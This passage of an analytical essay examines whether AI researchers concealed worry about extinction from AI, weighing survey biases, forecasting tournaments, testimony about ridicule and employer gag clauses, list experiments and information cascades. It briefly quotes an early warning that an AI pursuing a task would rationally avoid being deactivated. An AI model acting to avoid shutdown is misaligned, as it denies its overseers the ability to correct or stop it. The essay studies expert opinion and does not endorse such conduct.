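Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any result could support an alarming conclusion under that assumption.

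Dietterich is right that assuming HLMI will exist inflates the figure for some people. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if it does, puts the overall risk at 0.5%. But the first direct question does not include that assumption, and its median answer was also 5%.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey and later regretted it because its questions about extinction didn't include how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, one of the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that people who get less email, or who strongly want to be heard, were more likely to reply.

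If many researchers like Dietterich declined to take the survey, it would overstate concern. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds to this objection in an AI Impacts FAQ. The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not have declined for that reason before opening the survey. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a given question answered it. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the extinction question was less worried than everyone who answered it.

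That calculation leaves out the 492 people, about 15% of those who opened the survey, who answered nothing. If every one of them had given an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, the share of answers at 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. It is very unlikely that they all would have. Some must have been busy, and Grace points out that they could see only three pages of questions, of which only the third mentions extinction.

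The people who never opened the survey are a much larger group, and less is known about them. The survey team looked up public information on 589 of them and compared it with the same information for 369 respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as in the other group, and women were 66% as common. The comparison doesn't show what the people who never opened the survey thought. In the 2024 round, the team gave people a link for explaining why they had declined. Twelve replied, and two of those had declined partly to prevent effects they expected from such research, which were calls to slow AI progress and long-term risks getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Refusals of this kind would probably make the respondents look more worried than the field as a whole, but twelve replies are too few to show how common such refusals were.

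Some critics also distrust the survey because AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its effort into AI risk. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

If worried people were equally overrepresented in 2022 and 2023, both medians would be too high, but the comparison between them would still be fair. This bias could hide a rise only if it changed, for instance because worried researchers were less keen to take part in 2023 or unworried ones were keener. The $50 payment is not a good explanation for such a change, since the 2022 team usually offered money too.

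### People who had hardly thought about it

Grace's best evidence against the charge of bias comes from people with little interest in the subject. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest answers were "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", and "a little", for someone who has discussed it a few times. Among people who chose either answer, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

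Activists did not produce the 5% median. The respondents are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm about AI. Only about one in ten had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and the median would not fall if all of them were excluded.

But the same finding weakens the case that the survey uncovered hidden concern. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about a risk had no conviction to hide from colleagues, or to falsify in Kuran's sense, and no reason to feel relieved when Hinton spoke up. They considered the question for perhaps a minute and wrote down a small number that seemed reasonable.

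The first explanation requires that some people had thought about the danger, become worried and kept quiet. They must be among the respondents who had thought more about it, whose median answer was 9%, and among the 9% of all respondents in 2022 who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance. The many others who answered 5% or 10% show that most researchers did not find the idea absurd. Worried colleagues would have found it easier to speak up if they had known this.

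An estimate made up on the spot may also fail to reflect a real change in belief. A researcher who had never thought about extinction in 2022 might have read the letters, begun to take the danger seriously by October 2023, and still have written 5%. Bengio described such a change when he wrote that he had not been paying enough attention. ESPAI's question about how much thought respondents had given the subject could help detect it if the survey team published each year's answers side by side.

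### Percentages and odds

Small probabilities are hard to express, and the form of the question can change the answer greatly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed college graduates, mostly British and American, about the chance of extinction from AI. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

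The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which of them mattered. Either way, most of those graduates cannot have had a definite number in mind. The same may be true of many AI researchers who had hardly thought about the subject.

Grace doubts that the effect is large among researchers. It's hard to see why someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 5% rather than 0% or 1%. Many respondents also wrote 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant a tiny chance. She knew of no other experiment that had found such an effect.

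This is a good reply to the idea that respondents were rounding up, but a percentage scale could mislead people in another way. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* argued that people mostly see percentages used for things that might well happen, such as an election result, and odds used for lotteries. Someone who thinks an event is possible but very unlikely might therefore write 5% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, said that experts were probably less susceptible than the public because most of them already had views on the subject. This is less reassuring for ESPAI because many of its respondents had no such views.

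The wording was almost identical in every round of ESPAI, so it can't have created a false trend, but it could have hidden a real one among people with very low estimates. Someone whose estimate rose from one in a million to one in a thousand might have written 0% or 1% both times. The survey could detect changes in higher estimates, since the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points in 2023.

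### A tournament that changed few minds

The graduates' survey accompanied a much more demanding exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, the 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They estimated the chances of various disasters, wrote their reasons, and then spent months trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded.

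The median expert gave human extinction from any cause a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. They disagreed most about AI. Grace and colleagues report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
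| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' 3% is close to ESPAI's 5%, although the experts had thought about the question for months and were forecasting only to 2100. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

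After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions too far in the future for them ever to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. Participants suggested more mundane reasons in the discussion of the announcement. Half of the experts dropped out, one person had mostly forgotten the subject by the time feedback arrived, and another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated arguments.

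If months of paid argument barely changed people's estimates, it is not surprising that a one-sentence statement with no argument failed to change the median in ESPAI. That makes it more plausible that the flat median reflects unchanged views. But the tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so it tested whether people respond to arguments about AI, whereas Hinton and Bengio said that seeing what new systems could do changed their minds.

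Karger and colleagues found some evidence against the first explanation, pluralistic ignorance, which requires worried people to believe that they are nearly alone. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high other participants' long-range estimates would be. These participants may have been unusual, since someone who spends time at effective altruism meetups hears a lot of concern about AI. A worried researcher in an ordinary university department might have made the opposite mistake. ESPAI is little help here, because it asked respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher only about the date of HLMI. In 2023, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

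The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, between the two open letters. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how it brought together 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants to find out why they disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. They may disagree partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. If so, two people can disagree strongly about this century but less about the question that ESPAI's respondents answered, which has no date.

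### An audience at Harvard

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, ran a small panel survey at a public event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after.

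*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how 89 people estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. They answered ESPAI's question with two changes: they had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerated the change, because a small movement in the middle of the group pushed the median into the next range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

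People who knew little about the subject beforehand moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This may be why the tournament's participants hardly moved, since many of them already had firm views. It also suggests that the ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the risk could have been persuaded. If the public argument of 2023 reached them, it did not have the same effect as an hour with a committed speaker in person. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some of the Harvard effect may be politeness or social pressure, and they measured it immediately, before anyone had time to reconsider.

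The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their answers reflect that. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was about ten times that of ESPAI's researchers, though the question's new wording and the years between the surveys may explain some of the gap. Also before the talk, 93% agreed with the May statement's wording that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

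## What it cost to voice concern before ChatGPT, and since

In the early 2010s, AI researchers who talked about human extinction faced ridicule, and some feared for their careers. Most of the open ridicule seems to have faded by about 2016, seven years before the big public warnings. Since 2023, the penalties researchers describe have come mainly from employers, who have objected more to criticism of their companies and contact with outsiders than to general warnings about AI.

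If concern about AI became safe to voice in 2023, voicing it must have been risky before. But that doesn't prove that experts who stayed quiet were hiding concern, because they may never have thought about the subject.

### Ridicule in the early 2010s

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, gave the most detailed testimony. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it".

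Krueger became alarmed in 2012 while watching Hinton's online lectures on neural networks, and the next year he went to Montreal to study under Bengio. His memoir, *Diary of a doomer 12 years arguing about AI risk part 1*, describes his reception there. At first he kept quiet because he wasn't sure how people would react. Then a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI surpassed people. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

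The argument in the lab grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bengio sent the lab's mailing list a radio interview in which he had played down the danger, along with an article criticizing an open letter on AI research. Krueger replied that he agreed more with "the alarmists". The thread had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that virtually everyone he talked to about the risk at that time mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

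Krueger wrote the memoir more than a decade later, after years of campaigning, so he may remember the mockery as worse than it was. But he also reprints his email, which is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. He was a student then, but he doesn't sound frightened. He offered to discuss the subject with anyone, and wrote that the study of these risks was becoming "a reputable scientific field". He is now a professor at the university where his colleagues thought he was nuts. People whose careers went worse are less likely to write memoirs, but Krueger doesn't name anyone who lost a job or a grant over the subject.

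Krueger also looked for hidden concern and mostly didn't find it. He had expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it, he found, and he told the committee that "nobody was really thinking about it". The taboo may have been one reason they weren't. Even so, if Krueger is right, most of the researchers he met in 2013 had no private fear to reveal ten years later.

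### Loyalty to the field

Stuart Russell also met with hostility, although he was a Berkeley professor and had co-written the standard AI textbook. In October 2019, he complained in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a great deal of effort was going into "various forms of denial". He had heard researchers argue, for instance, that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI.

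Russell suspected the main reason was "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI research against anything that looked like an attack. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, had answered warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking by bringing up the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars. A researcher who warned of the danger could therefore expect colleagues to treat the warning as disloyalty, and a student or postdoc had much less protection than Russell.

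Russell kept his job and his audience but lost influence over the people building neural networks. In *Diary of a doomer 12 years arguing about AI risk part 2*, Krueger recalls that his own circle dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old fashioned AI", the tradition that machine learning had displaced. Krueger thinks deep learning researchers also didn't want to hear that success might be dangerous when their approach, after years as the underdog, was finally starting to work. Bengio gives a similar explanation for why he ignored the risk.

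By 2016, according to Krueger's memoir, open mockery had mostly given way to polite lack of interest. The influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine learning conference had given the subject some legitimacy. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they replied that this was cool and described their own work. He felt as if they wanted to change the subject and thought he belonged to a cult.

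If his dates are right, fear of ridicule doesn't explain well why the wave of warnings came in 2023 and not in 2017. But ridicule never disappeared completely. In April 2023, between the two open letters, Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing ai extinction* that the White House press secretary had recently been unable to stop laughing at a question about whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone. Krueger was still asking why more experts weren't weighing in. He told the Canadian committee that he initiated the one-sentence statement that hundreds of experts signed in May.

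### What researchers had already said in public

Some prominent people had been warning about AI for years by then. In April 2014 Hawking, Russell and Max Tegmark published an article arguing that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial", and Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it. An accompanying document on research priorities already contained a version of the argument about loss of control. In his email, Krueger quoted its warning that a system pursuing a task "would rationally avoid" being deactivated.

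In May 2015 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published a list of AI researchers who had publicly taken the risk seriously. It included Russell, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his email, Krueger pointed his labmates to another set of interviews about the risks, with researchers including Legg and the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber. The Asilomar principles followed in 2017. In his 2020 review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, Alexander called the book "a crystallized proof" that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about. Researchers who wanted to express concern therefore had respected colleagues who had done so publicly at least eight years before the 2023 statements.

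But the earlier statements were much milder than the one in 2023. LeCun could sign the 2015 letter because signing it meant endorsing little more than research, and Bengio could sign the Asilomar principles the year before he called the danger science fiction. Nobody who thought the risk was tiny could comfortably sign the 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

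Experts had therefore already voiced concern publicly before 2023, but mildly, and that year they became blunt. Some of the mildness was probably tactical. Krueger complained in his email that the 2015 research document lacked "a proper sense of urgency", and guessed that this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". If he was right, the organizers were understating their concern, which is close to what Kuran describes. But many signatories may have agreed with the mild wording.

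Experts can also avoid going on the record for reasons that have little to do with taboo. In 2018, Ford asked his 23 interviewees to guess when human-level AI would arrive, and five declined. Of the 18 who answered, only two let him attach their names to their dates, according to the chapter on the website of the book's publisher, Packt. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200.

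Ford's question was about timing, not danger, and many of the experts told him that the path to human-level AI was too uncertain for a date. Scientists may not want their names next to a forecast that could turn out to be decades off. The same people discussed the danger from AI under their own names elsewhere in the book, so their reluctance to put their names to a date isn't proof that they were afraid to speak.

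### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

According to Hendrycks, many in the field wrongly thought that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) tested a very similar claim in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. It surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges, such as 20–40%. The survey team averaged the predictions by treating each range as its midpoint.

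One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Another was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. AGI was deliberately left undefined in the survey, but the term usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of things as a person. The table compares the predictions with the answers to these and four other statements.

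| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is an important concern for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent progress is a significant step toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AI could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
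| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

If there had been pluralistic ignorance about the danger, researchers would have predicted a figure well below the true one. Their prediction on the catastrophe question was almost exactly right, which is the best direct evidence against Hendrycks's claim, at least for NLP researchers. The survey could detect such gaps, since researchers underestimated by 19 points how many colleagues thought most work in the field was dubious. In a longer version of the paper, Michael and colleagues (2022) suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to voice their criticism publicly.

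The average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are not. The typical respondent's guesses across the survey were off by about 20 points, partly because the ranges were so wide. Respondents guessed on average that 35% of their colleagues wanted governments to regulate NLP, not far from the true 41%, yet nearly a third chose the lowest range, 0–20%. The same could have happened with the catastrophe question, where the average could be accurate even though worried researchers felt isolated, if they guessed too low and unworried ones guessed too high. The published averages don't separate the two groups. The one comparable finding suggests the opposite, since the people most worried about AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament overestimated how worried others were.

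The sample was also small and unusual. The 327 respondents whose answers counted were about 5% of the researchers the team wanted to reach, and 58% lived in the United States. About three-quarters followed the field on Twitter, where they would have seen plenty of argument about AGI. Researchers who spent less time online may have judged their colleagues' views less accurately.

It is also unclear what the 36% who agreed were worried about. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed with a weaker version, so the number of seriously concerned researchers was probably higher. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may have had AI's existing record of harm in mind. Someone who expects careless officials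 to hand dangerous decisions to unreliable software could agree with the statement without sharing Hinton's fear of machines smarter than people.

The survey team also warn that the answers reflect "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Even when answering anonymously, respondents who recognize a statement as one camp's slogan may agree or disagree to show which side they are on. So the 36% may not purely measure private belief. The team argue that signaling should affect answers and predictions equally, so comparing the two would still be fair.

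On balance, the survey supports the view that concern existed before ChatGPT, but weakens the claim that researchers kept quiet because they didn't know their colleagues shared it. Anyone who knew that about a third of their colleagues thought a catastrophe plausible also knew that this was a minority view. Most of ESPAI's respondents that summer attributed such concerns largely to misunderstanding, so worried researchers may have stayed quiet because they correctly judged that most of their colleagues disagreed with them.

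The 2023 letters could still have made researchers' concern common knowledge. Researchers might each have guessed privately that a third of the field was worried without knowing that everyone else had guessed the same. Michael and colleagues wrote that the community already knew AGI was controversial, and that thanks to the survey it could now "know that we know". The Center for AI Safety hoped to create this kind of common knowledge when it published its statement.

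### Pressure from employers since 2023

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story. The contract is clear evidence that speaking out could cost an employee money, whereas fear of ridicule can be hard to document.

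That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all the signers who still worked at OpenAI.

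California closed part of this gap in January 2026, when its law on advanced AI, SB 53, came into force. The law bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers, even if the company has broken no law. But it doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to a newspaper, so it does little to make public warnings safer.

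In November 2026 staff at DeepMind's London office were protesting against a similar agreement. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* report that many had signed it as a condition of employment. Dozens discussed it internally, and one said that even an unenforceable clause was there "to basically intimidate people". Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The older contracts are still in dispute.

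These agreements aren't specifically about extinction. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, partly credits Google's retreat to Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who was protesting the company's work for Israel. An employee under such a clause can still say that AI in general might end humanity, as the heads of several labs have done, but saying that their own employer skipped an important safety test is riskier. The contracts may therefore make public statements vaguer without making them less alarming.

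Dismissals are harder to interpret. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Another, Jasmine Wang, says she accidentally opened an executive email that an OpenAI IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. These accounts come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who are all critics of OpenAI's conduct. Koch and Scorah also help whistleblowers. Neither account suggests that OpenAI fired anyone for worrying about extinction, but colleagues who followed the case might still decide to say less.

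A poll from October 2026 suggests that such caution is very common, but it is weak evidence. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt risky. The question covered safety, capability and accuracy together, so the 82% would include someone who didn't mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong. Of those who had stayed silent, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% said they feared losing equity.

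### When employers encourage concern

Experts can now also face pressure to voice concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies officially endorsed the letter, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), published the day the letter came out.

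An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI took little risk by signing a letter that the company supported, and not signing might have felt more awkward than signing. So the number of signatures is weaker evidence of private worry than it would have been ten years earlier. Some signatories went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race". The 2024 "right to warn" letter criticized the companies themselves, and no current OpenAI employee signed it by name.

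The statement is also milder than some of its coverage. It warns that AI could develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" but doesn't mention extinction, and Stan points out that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. ABC7 nevertheless headlined its story *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies and countries may need ways to coordinate.

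Support for a public statement can depend heavily on what it asks for. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. All three had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which committed their companies to nothing. They may have thought a ban unwise, or may not have wanted one because it would hurt their interests.

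Resigning is better evidence of sincerity than signing a statement that an employer approves of, because the person gives up a salary and sometimes equity. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he warned that the industry hadn't absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of racing toward superintelligence. But resignations can't show how many of those who stayed agreed with those who left.

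### How a list experiment could measure concealment

Testimony such as Krueger's shows that voicing concern could be unpleasant and that people feared worse. Contracts are stronger evidence because they record what an employer wanted to prevent, but they apply only to that employer's staff. The NLP survey shows how well researchers knew one another's views. None of this measures how many researchers held a belief they would not admit to.

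Social scientists use list experiments to measure how common a sensitive view is without respondents having to tell anyone, even the survey team, that they hold it. The team randomly divides the sample into two groups. People in one group read a few harmless statements, such as "I reviewed papers for a conference this year" and "I work mainly on images", and report only how many are true of them. People in the other group do the same with a list that also includes a sensitive statement, such as "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction".

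Because the groups are random, they should differ only by the extra statement:

share who hold the sensitive view = average count in the second group − average count in the first group

If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4, about 40% of the second group hold the view, though nobody can tell which ones. The team can then ask a third group the sensitive question directly and require named answers. If only 25% agree, about 15% of researchers are hiding their concern. If 50% agree, some are claiming more concern than they have, which is worth checking at a company that has endorsed a public warning.

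The method works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and if they count honestly. Anyone who agrees with every statement on the longer list reveals that they agree with the extra one, so the list needs harmless statements that few people agree with. The method also estimates only the share of people who agree with a single statement, so it can't show whether someone puts the risk at 10% or 60%.

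List experiments are also imprecise, because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, a list experiment with all 2,778 of ESPAI's 2023 respondents would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, compared with two for a direct question. With the 327 people in the NLP survey, the margin would be about 22 points, so the experiment could detect concealment only if it were very widespread.

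ESPAI and the NLP survey both used direct questions rather than a list experiment, and relied on anonymity, which removes most of the reasons to lie. A list experiment would be most interesting to run now on staff at the leading AI companies, since some have contracts that discourage criticism while others have employers who endorse warnings. But it could only show what they conceal today, not what researchers concealed in 2022.

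## When growing acceptance is evidence that the risk is real

Knowing exactly what AI researchers privately believe would not show whether they are right. Public warnings are evidence of danger only if the facts about AI affect what experts believe, and those beliefs affect what they say. If either link is missing, experts would give the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, so more warnings would be no reason to worry more.

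How strong a piece of evidence is depends on its likelihood ratio: how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a smoke alarm is 50 times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't. Its likelihood ratio is 50, and

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If an alarm is 50 times as likely to sound when there is a fire as when there isn't, someone who thought the odds of a fire were 1 to 100 should raise them to 1 to 2 on hearing it, which is a chance of about 33%. If the alarm sounds equally often with and without a fire, hearing it should not change the odds.

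### What silence is worth

For years most AI researchers said nothing in public about extinction. Their silence was good evidence that they weren't worried only if worried researchers could speak freely.

Imagine 100 experts picked at random from a field in which either 10% or 40% are concerned, and suppose that none of them speaks out. Unconcerned experts never speak out, and each concerned one does so with probability p, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio in favor of the lower figure is then

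[(1 − 0.1p) / (1 − 0.4p)]¹⁰⁰

| Chance that a concerned expert speaks (p) | Chance of total silence if 10% are concerned | Chance of total silence if 40% are concerned | Ratio in favor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% | 1.35 to 1 |
| 10% | 37% | 1.7% | 22 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.6% | about 1 in 5 billion | 29 million to 1 |

If concerned experts speak up half the time, silence is overwhelming evidence that few are concerned. If a penalty for speaking cuts that rate to 1%, silence is almost no evidence. In that case, an observer who initially thought it equally likely that few or many experts were concerned should be only 57% confident, after hearing nothing, that few are.

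Even a suspicion that experts are penalized for speaking makes their silence much weaker evidence. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that concerned experts speak half the time, but sees a 10% chance of a taboo that cuts this to 1%. The ratio then falls from 29 million to about 1.4, because total silence would be so surprising without a taboo that it suggests there is one.

Speaking out despite a penalty is much better evidence of what an expert thinks than signing a letter their employer endorses. Suppose 1% of concerned experts would speak out despite the penalty, but only 0.01% of unconcerned ones. A concerned expert is then 100 times as likely to speak out as an unconcerned one. If 60% of concerned employees and 30% of unconcerned ones sign the endorsed letter, a concerned employee is only twice as likely to sign.

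All these ratios measure evidence about what experts think, which may be much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Suppose either 40% or 10% of experts are concerned, and the chance that it is 40% is 60% if the danger is serious and 30% if it is slight. Learning for certain that 40% are concerned would then double the odds that the danger is serious, and learning that only 10% are would divide those odds by 1.75. Even the silence with a ratio of 29 million can't change the odds by more than that. If experts are no more likely to worry about a serious danger than about a slight one, their opinions have a ratio of 1, however sincere they are.

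### What two observers should have concluded

Consider two people at the end of 2023. One had read ESPAI's 2022 results and knew that nearly half the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The other had never seen a survey and had assumed from researchers' silence that hardly any of them were worried.

If experts had only become more willing to speak, the survey reader learned almost nothing about the danger from their warnings. The other person should have changed his mind considerably, because he had been wrong about what experts thought. One reason AI Impacts gives for collecting researchers' guesses, even unreliable ones, is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, which would be very reassuring if true. But his estimate of the risk should have risen no higher than the survey reader's. If he raised it because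 many experts were worried, and then again because more of them were saying so, he counted the same concern twice.

If new evidence had changed experts' beliefs, both observers had something to learn. Some of that evidence was available to anyone who had tried ChatGPT, but an expert's surprise was further evidence. GPT-4 contradicted Bengio's published view of what neural networks lacked, and most of its users had never had such a detailed expectation. His warning is also better evidence than one from somebody who had been warning about AI for ten years and would probably have signed the May statement whatever GPT-4 could do. But Bengio was surprised by how capable the systems were, so both observers should have changed their views about timing more than about whether people could control such systems.

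If experts had merely copied one another, both people should have counted only the original opinions as evidence. Suppose the median in ESPAI had risen from 5% to 10% because respondents adopted Hinton's estimate. The survey reader would have learned very little beyond what Hinton thought.

### Information cascades

Copying others can be reasonable for each person and still leave the group badly informed. Two 1992 papers set out the theory, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. Banerjee's example is a choice between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better. Of 100 people, 99 then receive a private hint that B is better, but the one person with a hint in favor of A chooses first and goes to A. The second person sees this, concludes that the two hints cancel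 out, and goes to A because she slightly favored it to begin with. She would have gone to A whichever hint she had received, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. All 100 end up in restaurant A, though between them they had strong evidence for B.

The same thing can happen to opinions about AI. Suppose researchers announce in turn whether they think the danger is serious. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and follows it when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two researchers both call the danger serious, the third will agree even if her own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so even the thousandth announcement adds no information beyond the first two. When the first two agree, everyone who follows them is wrong one time in five. If 100 researchers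 had instead written down their hints in secret, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Anonymous surveys don't solve this problem, because people sincerely hold the view they have copied and will report it in secret too.

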